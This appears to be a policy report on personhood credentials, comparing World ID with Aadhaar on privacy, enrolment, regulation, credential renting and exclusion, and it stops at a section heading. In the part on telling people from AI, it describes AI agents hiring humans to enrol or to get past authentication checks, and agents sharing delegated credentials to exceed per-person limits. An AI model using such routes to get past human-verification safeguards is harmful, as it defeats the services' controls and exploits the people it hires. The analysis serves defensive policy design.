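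According to Fortune (2025), the company says that it stores no biometric data and that verification information stays on the holder's phone. That may be true of the company, but it is misleading about the system. Dock, summarising a talk with Kim Hamilton Duffy of Tools for Humanity, says that the system keeps a code derived from each iris in distributed storage. The system needs such a code to recognise someone who has already enrolled.

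Splitting the codes still improves on keeping them in one database, because a thief would have to break into several organisations. But Wang and colleagues note that World's published protocol assumes that most of the parties are honest and that all of them follow its steps. Users therefore have to trust a few organisations not to pool their shares.

### A face check for everyday use

A credential on a phone can be stolen or sold, and an iris scan at enrolment doesn't prevent that. WorldDAO describes a second check, Face Authentication, meant to show that the person using a World ID is the one who enrolled. The phone compares a new selfie with the photograph the Orb took, which is one reason World began storing those photographs on users' phones.

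In August 2026, World's developers drafted specifications for a different version, in which the phone sends a raw image of the person's face to an enclave. An enclave is a sealed part of a cloud server that the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Software in the enclave compares the faces and signs the result. A zero-knowledge proof then ties that result to the person's credential and to the particular request.

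| Who can see the raw face image | Check on the phone | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| The holder's phone | Yes | Yes |
| Matching software in the enclave | Not involved | Yes |
| The cloud provider | Not involved | No, if the enclave works as designed |
| The website asking for the check | No | No |

Wang and colleagues point out that the matching software in the draft is closed, so users would have to trust its provider to compare faces correctly. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) quotes an assurance from Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, that "everything is open source and auditable", which seems to conflict with the use of closed software. However, the specifications are drafts, and World's documentation still describes a check on the phone.

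The face check makes World more like Aadhaar because each service that requires it brings back the daily biometric match that a secret key was supposed to replace. World says that people have used more than 475 million proofs, but that figure does not measure how many genuine holders the face check has rejected.

The risk to users also depends on what a biometric match lets someone do. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that using iris codes only to spot duplicates exposes users to few direct threats, since an attacker could do little except defraud Worldcoin. Biometrics that authorise payments are much more dangerous, because a thief who fools them can take the user's money.

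### Eighteen million people in three years

| Date | People verified | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10 million | |
| June 2025 | 13 million | 600,000 |
| September 2025 | 16.9 million | 1.3 million |
| April 2026 | 17.9 million | 140,000 |
| July 2026 | More than 18 million | Unclear because of rounding |

These are World's own totals, as reported by Biometric Update, Fortune, AAP, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) and PYMNTS. Growth fell by almost 90% after September 2025. That month, Eightco, which invests in World's cryptocurrency, announced in a release carried by AAP that World aimed to reach 100 million people within a year. By July 2026, World had reached about 18% of that target.

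World's original target was a billion people. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a Business Insider report, says World has reached less than 2% of that target. At its pace over the seven months to April 2026, World would need more than 500 years to reach the rest. The site suggests that people may be reluctant to hand over biometric data, and adds that they have to visit an Orb in person.

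Aadhaar grew far faster than World ID. UIDAI had 84 million records within about 16 months of issuing its first number. At its 2012 pace of a million enrolments a day, it would have needed less than three weeks to enrol as many people as World has. Aadhaar is also used far more. World's total of 475 million proofs comes to about 26 for each verified person, while Aadhaar now handles 475 million authentications in five days.

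There is no full breakdown of World's users by country. In June 2025 Fortune listed Mexico, Germany, Japan, Korea, Portugal and Thailand among the places where people had enrolled. Catalan News cites reports that World scanned the eyes of over 300,000 people in Spain, a large share of them young, before the regulator intervened. World had enrolled just over 4 million people worldwide by then, so about 7% of them may have been in Spain.

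### What a payment does that a requirement does not

World offered people its cryptocurrency in exchange for letting it scan their eyes. People will sign up only if the payment and the use they expect to get from the ID outweigh the trip and their worries about privacy. Few services accepted a World ID in its early years, so the payment had to be the main reason to sign up. The same sum matters much more to someone who earns a few dollars a day than to an office worker, so a payment will draw in poorer people first, including some who would rather have kept their biometrics private.

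In 2022, before Worldcoin's public launch, MIT Technology Review published an investigation by Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi, who had interviewed more than 35 people in six countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Sudan. They found recruiters offering cash, gifts and promises of future wealth, often to people who did not understand what they were agreeing to. They concluded that Worldcoin's representatives had used deceptive marketing and failed to obtain meaningful informed consent. The project was still in a trial phase, and interviews cannot establish how common these practices were. However, later complaints in richer countries were similar. In February 2024, crowds queued in Barcelona to exchange a scan for cryptocurrency.

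Indians who did not enrol in Aadhaar risked losing their rations or pension, or being unable to file a tax return. The pressure to enrol lasted as long as they needed those things, and it grew as more offices asked for the number. People who ignored World lost only the payment it offered for enrolling. The payment put much less pressure on people, but it gave them a reason to enrol once and little reason to keep using the credential. It also created a motive for fraud that a free ID lacks, since every extra enrolment is worth money.

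### What courts and regulators ordered

| Country | Order | Main grounds | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024: stop collecting and using data for three months | Children, poor information, no way to withdraw consent | Relaunch postponed in February 2026 |
| Germany | December 2024: offer deletion, obtain explicit consent, erase some records | Some data lacked a sufficient legal basis | Company contested the order; still listed under a ban or enforcement in April 2026 |
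| Brazil | January 2025: stop paying for iris scans | Payment could undermine free consent | Still listed in April 2026 |
| Kenya | May 2025: stop, and delete the data within seven days | No adequate impact assessment; tokens used to induce consent | Still listed in April 2026 |
| Indonesia | May 2025: suspend operations | Suspected registration breaches | Not named in the April 2026 list |

The list, from Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*, also includes Hong Kong, Portugal and South Korea. It is not presented as complete, so Indonesia's absence does not mean that the suspension there has ended. Ten months earlier, Fortune had named six countries where people were enrolling, and three of them are on the list.

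Spain was the first European country to act against Worldcoin. Forkast's *Spain hits pause on Worldcoin’s data collection over privacy concerns* reports that the data protection agency, the AEPD, gave the company 72 hours to pause data collection and barred it from using data it had already collected. European law limits such emergency orders to three months. The longer investigation fell to the Bavarian authority, BayLDA, whose *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2025) calls it the authority's first large Europe-wide case.

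The Bavarian regulator BayLDA (2024) ordered World to provide a deletion procedure that complied with European law within a month of the decision taking effect. It also required World to obtain explicit consent for certain steps and to erase some records collected without a sufficient legal basis. World replied that the findings "largely pertain to outdated operations and technologies", according to BeInCrypto, and said it would contest the order. World had a point about the old iris codes, which it had already deleted. ID Tech Wire corrected *German Regulator Orders Worldcoin to Delete Biometric Data Over GDPR Violations* (2024) after learning this, removing a sentence about the codes' deletion.

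World still has to keep the shares of users who leave if it wants to stop them from enrolling again and getting a second credential, so they cannot have all their data deleted. World calls its system "anonymous by design", and European data protection law does not cover truly anonymous data. But the shares exist so that the system can recognise a particular person's eyes, which makes it hard to argue that they are anonymous. UIDAI never had to resolve this conflict between deletion and preventing duplicates, because Indian law gives each resident a number for life and UIDAI keeps records even after people die.

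In January 2026 Tools for Humanity emailed the Spanish agency about its latest plans, and AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) reproduces the email. The agency answered on 13 February with a formal warning that the planned iris scanning could break the law. PPC Land explains that the warning was a preventive step, not a fine or a finding of any violation. It was still enough to delay the relaunch planned for Barcelona. MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reports that the agency announced the postponement three days later.

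The decisions by the Kenyan court and the Brazilian regulator matter most for other issuers, because they concerned whether a person who is paid for a scan has freely agreed to it. Indian judges had to decide how far the state could force people to use Aadhaar. An issuer that can neither compel people nor pay them has to offer a credential that is useful in itself.

### The search for a use

With most of its announcements in 2026, World tried to provide that usefulness. In April it released a new version of World ID that any app could build in, and named Tinder, Zoom, Docusign, the identity company Okta and the shopping platform Shopify among its partners. According to ForkLog, the new version also lets users have several keys for one account and recover access after a loss. This should help people whose only credential was on a lost phone.

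World now offers three levels of proof, which Biometric Update ranks from a selfie check (lowest) to an official ID to an Orb scan (highest). In October the World ID app became available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that the highest level still requires a visit to an Orb. The number of countries with the app is therefore a poor guide to where people can prove that they are unique. The lower levels are easier to reach, but a selfie taken at home is open to the same deepfakes that Indian police say defeated Aadhaar's face check.

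That month, World also announced that Zoom, the investment firm Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck were adopting its technology. Verified people get a blue badge on Zoom calls, and the companies can decide which calls require one. The financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. The announcement was only partly new, since Zoom and VanEck had already appeared among the partners in April. World has been marketing its tools to banks since at least this year, but neither Bain Capital nor VanEck is a bank, and checking colleagues on a video call is very different from deciding who can open an account.

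Matt Moynahan, who heads GetReal Security, compared the Zoom badge to "a blue checkmark for your face" and said anyone asked to adopt World should examine it closely. His company sells deepfake protection, which makes it a competitor.

World's other new market is AI agents. PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* describes AgentKit, a set of tools that World released with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in March 2026. AgentKit lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent. Unchained reported a trial in which agents bought 500 hats from an online shop that allowed one hat per verified person. Nobody got extra hats by running extra agents, but few people would go to much trouble to cheat for a hat, so concert tickets would have been a harder test.

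None of this had produced a surge in enrolment by the summer. Between April and July, World's total rose from 17.9 million to "more than 18 million", which could mean a gain of about 100,000 to just over a million. The October launches are too recent to judge.

### An issuer that can run out of money

Indian taxpayers fund UIDAI, whereas World needs investors or customers. In June 2026 Tools for Humanity, which had more than 500 staff, began laying people off. Its information security chief and its head of legal affairs and privacy had left in the preceding months. In July the World Foundation raised $52.5 million by selling tokens to investors, and said it wanted the protocol to support itself through fees from apps that use it.

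Fees from apps would be a steadier income than token sales, but they would also give a private issuer a commercial motive to encourage more apps to require its credential. UIDAI achieved a similar spread for Aadhaar partly through government orders. If the issuer failed, its users could lose access everywhere that accepted no alternative.

### Why nobody has gone hungry for lack of a World ID

Aadhaar's worst failures came to light because people lost something they needed. A widow whose fingerprint failed went home without rice, and researchers could find her and ask what had happened. Someone whom an Orb rejects can usually carry on as before and has little reason to complain. The lack of recorded exclusions from World is therefore very weak evidence that it would exclude few people if a job or a bank account depended on it.

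World's users are also not representative of a whole population. They chose to enrol, own a smartphone and could reach an Orb, and in Spain many of them were young. The people who had most trouble with Aadhaar were older, did manual work or had no fixed address. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that eye disorders may make iris recognition less accurate, and that alcohol may cause false rejections by dilating the pupils. Cataracts and other eye diseases are more common in old age, so even a published rejection rate for World's present users would probably understate the rate for a whole population.

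Fraud is hard to judge for the same reason. A second World ID has so far been worth little more than a token payment. If well-paid online work required one, people would have a much stronger financial incentive to bribe Orb operators, as they did with Aadhaar's enrolment operators once people could use an Aadhaar number to open a bank account.

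## Can a personhood credential tell a person from an AI agent?

A personhood credential cannot by itself tell a person from an AI agent. It shows that somebody enrolled, but an AI agent with access to the holder's secret key can use it as well as the holder can. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a system designed around it that lets people have programs browse for them, as long as each program uses its owner's allowance.

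### Four things a website might want to know

Suppose a post reaches a forum under Meera's pseudonym. The forum might want to know any of four things:

- A person once enrolled with the issuer.
- Someone now controls that person's key.
- That person is present now.
- That person approved this action.

A credential alone supports only the claims about enrolment and control of the key. If Meera's nephew has borrowed her phone, or she has rented her credential to someone who runs bots, the forum receives the same proof as it would from Meera herself.

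A new face scan is evidence that Meera is present, but not that she has read the post. She might scan her face whenever the bot operator asks. She can also approve something without being present when it happens, for example by telling an agent to buy a ticket as soon as sales open.

| Check | A person enrolled | Someone controls the key | The person is present now | The person approved this action |
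|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | No | No | No | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Credential plus a new face scan | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a fake passes | No |
| Credential delegated to an agent | Yes | Yes, at the time of delegation | No | Only in general terms |
| Face scan tied to one task | Yes | Not tested | Only when approving, unless a fake passes | Yes, if they understood the task |
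| Signature from a bot's operator | No | No | No | No |

### Can AI pass as a person offline?

Personhood credentials depend on AI being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or break strong cryptography. Adler and colleagues said in 2024 that it could do neither.

An AI agent has no living eyes for an Orb to scan, but it can hire a person who does. The marketplace RentAHuman opened its listings to AI agents as well as people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta, 2026) found 303 live listings there in February 2026, when the site advertised 539,000 registered workers. The study concluded that the 12,049 "total bounties" claimed by the site was the number of openings for workers in all its listings to date. Porcelli notes that the tasks in the study included credential fraud and getting past authentication checks.

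*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings in May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Physical tasks, proof of location or repeated check-ins appeared in 75.0% of listings from accounts labelled as agents or bots and 55.3% of those from accounts labelled as human. The sample was not random, so the gap may not hold for the whole market.

When an AI system hires someone to enrol, the issuer gives a credential to a person who plans to hand it to software. The premise still literally holds, because the AI has not passed as a person. In-person enrolment can limit the number of credentials to the number of people willing to turn up, which is useful but much weaker than keeping AI out.

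The fake videos that allegedly passed Aadhaar's face check in Ahmedabad suggest that remote face checks weaken even that limit. Adler and colleagues had already urged standards bodies to reconsider how much they trusted selfies as proof of identity.

A fake face does more harm at enrolment than at login. If the issuer enrols people in person and uses selfies only for later logins, each fake gives an attacker the use of one existing credential. If people can also enrol by selfie, an attacker can get credentials for people who don't exist, so the number of credentials no longer depends on how many humans take part.

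### Has AI broken the cryptography?

The premise about cryptography has weakened since 2024. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers found with one of the company's models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

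In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the US standards institute's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

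Neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected standards or said whether the attacks break or only weaken them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). Some warnings sounded more urgent. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the US National Security Agency as saying that the discoveries and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat". It also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

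If Prince is right, the problem could affect many personhood credentials. Porcelli's design uses RSA signatures, and Schnorr's protocol usually runs on elliptic curves. An attacker who worked out an issuer's signing key could create any number of credentials without enrolling anyone, and websites could not tell them from real ones. That would be far worse than bribing an enrolment operator, who still has to process applicants one at a time. But nobody has publicly shown that AI can work out such a key.

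Issuers can prepare by making their algorithms easy to replace. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that being able to replace algorithms matters more than faith in any single one. Moving to a post-quantum algorithm once may not be enough, because Anthropic has published theoretical weaknesses in two of them. Johnson reports that the weaknesses are not serious enough to stop using the algorithms.

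Replacing an algorithm could be quick if phones can fetch new credentials automatically. If every holder has to return to an enrolment centre, an emergency replacement would create a backlog like Aadhaar's for children's biometric updates.

### When holders lend, rent or sell

A credential holder can put a bot online without faking a face or breaking an algorithm. She can enrol honestly, pass every check and then hand over control by lending her phone to a relative, renting out her credential for a week or selling the key permanently. De-duplication does not catch this, because the issuer has still given one credential to one real person.

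In May 2023, before Worldcoin's public launch, people were selling World IDs for as little as $30, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* reports that the buyers were in China, where Worldcoin did not operate, and the sellers were in countries including Cambodia and Kenya. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* adds that speculators allegedly persuaded people there to enrol and then sell their IDs and tokens.

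Some reports described this as a trade in iris scans, but Worldcoin said the problem was the sale of IDs. In a statement quoted by cryptonewz (2023), Worldcoin said people had an incentive to sign up for an ID that then went to a third party's app. The buyer's phone then held a credential issued from a scan of the seller's eyes.

Worldcoin announced countermeasures, but the complaints continued. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT accused World of allowing a black market in verified accounts, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. The reports are good evidence that people sold IDs, but we can't infer from a price of $30 how many were sold.

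One way to discourage sales is to make it easy for the seller to cheat the buyer. Idena, a blockchain project that verified people with puzzles, locked 20% of each member's earnings as a deposit. Anyone who withdrew the deposit lost their verified status. A seller could therefore take the buyer's money, withdraw the deposit and leave the buyer with a worthless account.

This discouraged selling but not renting. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers Idena from August 2019 to May 2022. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve picture puzzles during the same two minutes, so hardly anyone could run more than one account. Bots failed to create fake accounts during the period, and members earned $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work.

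Operators called "puppeteers" held the keys and controlled the accounts but got members to keep solving the puzzles. Some operators paid them. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Nikulin founded Idena, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

Idena is strong evidence that a system can keep bots out and still let a few operators control thousands of accounts. But its cash rewards gave operators an unusually direct reason to collect accounts. A credential that paid nothing would attract fewer operators until it gave access to something they could profit from.

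World's main defence is its face check. Value The Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents* also describes a "human continuity" feature that checks that the same person is present across sessions. This should make it much harder to sell a World ID outright, because the buyer would need the seller to scan her face again. It does less to stop people renting out their IDs, since a person who is paid regularly has a reason to keep scanning her face.

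Porcelli describes two cryptographic proposals, neither of which is a standard yet. One would reveal a holder's identity if they used their tokens too often in one place. The other would let a buyer steal the seller's secret, which would make selling risky.

### What a campaign would cost

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging a system by how much an attacker must pay for each extra credential. Ideally, a person could get one credential for free but could not get a second at any price. In practice, the price of a second depends on what other people charge to hand over theirs.

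Suppose renting a credential costs r a day and a service allows each person k actions a day. A campaign that wants A actions a day for T days needs A/k credentials and pays

rAT / k, or r/k for each action.

Idena's rewards give a rough idea of r. A payment of $2 to $14 every one to three weeks comes to between 10 cents and $2 a day. A World ID bought for $30 would cost about 8 cents a day if it worked for a year.

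Suppose r, the price of one credential for one day, is 50 cents. An influence campaign wants to make 100,000 posts a day for 30 days on a forum that allows ten posts per person per day. It needs 10,000 credentials and pays $150,000, or 5 cents a post. If the forum cuts the limit to one post a day, the campaign needs 100,000 credentials and pays $1.5 million.

Now suppose each action is worth v to whoever pays for the campaign. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, renting loses money when r/k is greater than v, so the limit deters the campaign when

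k < r / v.

However, a limit of one action a month would not make each action cost a month's rent, because the operator could rent each credential for a single day. An action therefore never costs more than r. If an action is worth more than r, no limit can make renting at that price unprofitable. The values in this table are invented.

| Activity | Value of one action | Limit that makes renting at 50 cents a day unprofitable |
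|---|---|---|
| Spam message | 0.1 cents | Fewer than 500 a day |
| Political post | 10 cents | Fewer than 5 a day |
| Fake product review | $5 | None |
| Resold concert ticket | $50 | None |

The operator has to find enough people as well as pay them. At one comment per credential, the nearly 18 million fake comments in the 2017 net neutrality consultation would have required about as many people as World has ever verified. Renting their credentials at 50 cents each would have cost only $9 million, but recruiting nearly all of World's users would have attracted attention. The rent would also have risen once the cheapest sellers ran out.

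Limiting how many accounts an operator can run is therefore useful even when it does not show who is typing. It can cut millions of fake accounts to thousands, and after each ban the operator has to find another person instead of opening another account.

The cap burdens honest users whether or not it works. In the forum example, a political post is worth 10 cents, so the campaign's 3 million posts are worth $300,000. With a cap of ten posts a day, the campaign costs half that, so it goes ahead. If the forum has 10 million honest users and each spends 50 cents' worth of time getting a credential, together they spend $5 million worth of time on a rule that did not stop the campaign. Anyone who cannot get a credential loses access to the forum, even though the campaign can keep posting with rented ones.

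A cap is therefore most worthwhile where each fake action is worth little and abuse needs enormous volume, as with spam, and least worthwhile where a few hundred people renting out their credentials can do the damage, as with reviews of a small hotel. The burden on honest users is easier to justify if one enrolment works for many services.

### Poorer people as the likely sellers

Operators of AI agents would look for the cheapest credential sellers, who would mostly be people with little money and little use for the services that accept the credentials. A woman who never visits an American forum, for example, loses nothing if it bans her pseudonym. The trade in World IDs reportedly followed this pattern.

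Ohlhaver and colleagues found that some of Idena's pools were cooperative, which gives some support to the argument that adults may reasonably choose to earn money this way. But they also found better-informed members controlling less-informed ones, who may not have understood what they had given up. If a job later requires the credential, the seller may discover that the operator has already got her banned there.

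Penalties for renting would fall mainly on the seller too, because the credential is hers and the operator's name appears nowhere. Services might also refuse credentials from countries with many sellers, which would shut out honest people there. Operators may not need to pay the market price. Some ration dealers in Jharkhand kept their customers' cards, and an employer or moneylender could do the same with phones.

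### Handing a task to an agent openly

Many people will want an agent to book a train or compare insurance for them. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a 2025 position paper, argues that people need explicit ways to give agents authority, and that agents should identify themselves as AI.

An agent linked to a World ID through World's AgentKit can prove that a unique person backs it, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* says the user generates an access key and links the agent to it. In a trial that sold hats, agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the order by themselves.

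The shop could limit each person to one hat, but it could not tell from the proof whether the person had approved that order at that price. AgentKit works with a payment standard that lets agents pay without a human approving each step, which is convenient for buying a hat but risky for a bank transfer. Honest delegation also looks the same as renting out a credential. Porcelli notes that, under his own design, a website cannot tell whether the program using a token works for the person who enrolled or for someone who paid her.

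*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes BIND, a method meant to prove that a person approved a particular task. BIND converts a new face scan into a string of bits and combines the string with a code for the agent and its task. An identity provider that already has the person's face on file can later recover the code.

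| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Write the task "10" with each bit repeated three times | 111000 |
| Scan Meera's face when she approves | 101100 |
| Combine the two, writing 1 wherever they differ, to make the agent's token | 010100 |
| Look up Meera's face on file, which differs slightly | 101110 |
| Combine the token with the face on file | 111010 |
| Take the majority in each group of three | 10 |

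The repetition corrects the small difference between two scans of the same face. A scan of a stranger's face, such as 010011, would produce the wrong task, "01", and a hash stored with the token would reveal the error.

In tests on one set of face photographs, BIND accepted no false matches and 96% of genuine ones, so even there one genuine approval in 25 would fail. The system also needs a good liveness check, because a convincing fake could produce much the same bits as Meera's face. Meera also has to understand what she is approving, which is hard if the agent describes the task badly.

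Users also lose anonymity under BIND. The identity provider logs who gave approval, and a second provider logs the agent and the task, so together they can work out who authorised what. A bank may want that record, but the operator of a counselling website should not.

Delegation is harder to check when agents pass work to other agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found that OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access to an account, works well for one handover but not for a chain of them. Each handover should narrow what the next agent may do, so that permission to book a flight cannot be used to empty an account. The paper also points out that a valid credential cannot guarantee an agent's behaviour, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

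The Internet Engineering Task Force's Web Bot Auth working group is standardising signatures that let bots identify themselves to websites. A signature can show which company runs a crawler, but Porcelli notes that the group has left the end user out of its scope. A shop therefore cannot tell from the signatures whether 1,000 agents from one AI company are working for 1,000 customers or for one.

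### Counting one person with many agents

A service that gave every agent its own allowance would not effectively limit anyone's use. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that proof of personhood does not carry over to agents, because copying an agent costs almost nothing. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of company systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one.

Counting people makes more sense. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes one root credential per person, with each agent tied to its owner so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. If the forum allows Meera ten posts a day, she can write them herself or divide them among 50 agents, but the total stays at ten.

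The allowance should depend on the activity. In a vote or a sale of scarce tickets, extra agents should never give anyone a larger share. A library website could let agents read far more pages than a person would, since the main cost is running the servers. A forum may want to label posts written by AI, but it cannot rely on a credential for this, because Meera can paste in text that an agent wrote.

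Tying agents to owners could undermine privacy. If Meera's agents carried the same owner code everywhere, the forum and the counselling website could use it to link her accounts. A different owner code at each service would prevent that, and each service could still enforce its own limit.

Europe's new digital identity wallets cannot yet enforce such a limit. Every EU member state must offer one by December 2026, and Porcelli would use them to give each person a fixed number of anonymous tokens. But the current wallet design lets people delete a pseudonym and create another, so someone could exceed the cap by collecting a new set of tokens with each pseudonym.

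Delegations also need an expiry date. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the delegation never expired, the agent could go on using the dead person's allowance, and an issuer that kept no names could not check the death register.

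## How many people could a compulsory personhood credential lock out?

A limit on accounts works only if a website can refuse people who have no credential, and some of those people will be honest. A compulsory personhood credential that people had to keep on their own smartphones would lock out about 46% of people aged 15 and over in India, and about 37% of adults worldwide. Both are rough estimates, because no country has tried this. But most of the people counted in each estimate don't have their own smartphone, and surveys measure smartphone ownership fairly well.

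### The formula

A person has to obtain the credential, have a device to keep it on, and pass whatever check the issuer or website runs. Define four shares:

- c is the share of people who can obtain a credential.
- d is the share of those people who have a device that can hold it.
- f is the share of those with a device who persistently fail the check.
- b is the share of those failures that a fallback rescues.

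The share locked out is then

1 − c × d × (1 − f(1 − b)).

Of 1,000 Indians, 970 would be able to obtain a credential (c = 97%), and 553 of those would own a smartphone (d = 57%). About 28 of the 553 would keep failing the check (f = 5%), and the fallback would work for 14 of them (b = 50%). That would leave 539 people with a working credential and 461 without one.

### Where the inputs come from

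National ID coverage is the best guide to c if issuers accept national IDs. About 97% of Indian adults had an Aadhaar number in 2019, and coverage across all ages was about 94% in late 2025. In low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults have an ID, according to Biometric Update. An issuer that required everyone to visit a special scanner, as World does for its highest level of proof, would start with a far lower c.

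For India, d comes from a government survey of 34,950 households in early 2025. The Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025) gives the share of people who own a phone and the share of those owners whose phone is a smartphone. Multiplying the two shares for each group and combining the groups gives smartphone ownership of about 57% among people aged 15 and over. This may be slightly high, because the survey found that 70.2% owned a phone of any kind, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Comprehensive Modular Survey*, while the World Bank's *Mobile-Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025) reports 65% of Indian adults.

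Worldwide, 68% of adults own a smartphone, according to the same World Bank release. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, gives 54%, but as a share of the whole population, including children.

The values of f and b are assumptions, because nobody has measured either for a personhood credential and the Aadhaar data are too poor to settle them even for fingerprints. The range of 1% to 10% for f covers the earlier estimates of how many Aadhaar users can never rely on their fingerprints, but f could be close to zero for a credential that needed no biometric check after enrolment. The middle value of 50% for b may be optimistic if the fallback is a text message, since most Indian adults had no correct phone number linked to their Aadhaar in 2019.

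| Input | India, low | India, middle | India, high | World, low | World, middle | World, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c: can obtain a credential | 99% | 97% | 94% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| d: have a suitable device | 85% | 57% | 44% | 85% | 68% | 52% |
| f: persistently fail (assumed) | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| b: rescued by a fallback (assumed) | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
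| Locked out | 16% | 46% | 62% | 18% | 37% | 56% |

In the low cases, people can keep a credential on someone else's phone. About 85.5% of Indian households have at least one smartphone. Worldwide, GSMA counts 4.1 billion adults who use mobile internet on their own device and another 710 million people, including children, who use somebody else's. Even if all 710 million were adults, the two groups together would make up about 85% of the world's adults.

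In the high cases, the credential requires a smartphone with a SIM card registered in the holder's own name, as some digital services already do. The World Bank (2025) found that 23% of phone owners in low- and middle-income countries use a SIM registered to someone else. The high cases apply that share to smartphone owners in India and worldwide, which probably overstates how many people would be locked out.

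In the middle case, a worldwide requirement would lock out about 2 billion adults. In India it would lock out around half a billion people.

### Device access matters far more than biometric failure

One way to compare the inputs is to fix them one at a time and leave the others at their middle values.

| Change | Locked out in India | Locked out worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 37% |
| Everyone can obtain a credential | 44% | 34% |
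| Everyone has a suitable device | 5% | 7% |
| Nobody persistently fails the check | 45% | 35% |

Perfect biometrics would barely reduce the number of people excluded. This result doesn't depend much on the values assumed for f and b, because lack of a device excludes more people than failed checks whenever 1 − d is larger than f(1 − b). Even if 10% of people persistently failed and had no fallback, lack of a device would exclude more people until 90% of people had one.

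The order is different at a ration shop, because the dealer owns the machine and the customer only has to scan a finger. There, d is effectively 100%, so the remaining causes of exclusion are missing records and failed scans. A credential on the holder's phone requires each person to supply the equipment, which Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, calls the "smartphone trap".

In this table, women have a higher lockout rate than men. The rates use the middle values of c, f and b for every group, so they differ between groups only because smartphone ownership differs.

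| Indians aged 15 and over | Own a phone | Own a smartphone | Locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban men | 90% | 80% | 24% |
| Rural men | 81% | 64% | 40% |
| Urban women | 72% | 62% | 41% |
| Rural women | 48% | 37% | 65% |

Across low- and middle-income countries, 73% of men and 64% of women own a smartphone, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap hardly changed in 2025. Overall ownership is still rising, and about 250 million more people began using their own smartphone to go online in 2024, so estimates of how many people would be locked out should fall over time. They may fall slowly among the people who remain, since 69% of South Asians without a phone told the World Bank that they could not afford one.

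### Does a shared phone count?

The difference between 16% and 46% in India comes mostly from whether people may share a phone. In the government survey, 95.7% of rural women aged 15 to 24 had used a mobile phone in the previous three months, but only 51.7% owned one. The survey counts a shared phone as belonging to whoever uses it most, which in many families will be a husband or father.

Even if an app held a separate credential for each family member, anyone who could unlock the phone might be able to use them all. The World Bank found that 40% of phone owners in the developing countries it surveyed had no password. CEDA, an Indian university research centre, warns in *Digital dreams, gendered realities* that sharing phones limits women's privacy and lets relatives decide when they may go online. The low estimate counts a woman as included even if her husband controls her credential or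 rents it out.

The low estimate for India also assumes that the household's smartphone has a working connection. NCAER's *IHDS Research Digest July 2026* (2026) reports that 27.5% of Indian households were offline in a survey from 2022 to 2024. In the government's early 2025 survey, 13.7% had no internet access at home. Growth in internet access between the surveys may explain part of the difference. If the older figure were still right, the low estimate would rise from 16% to 28%.

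### What the formula leaves out

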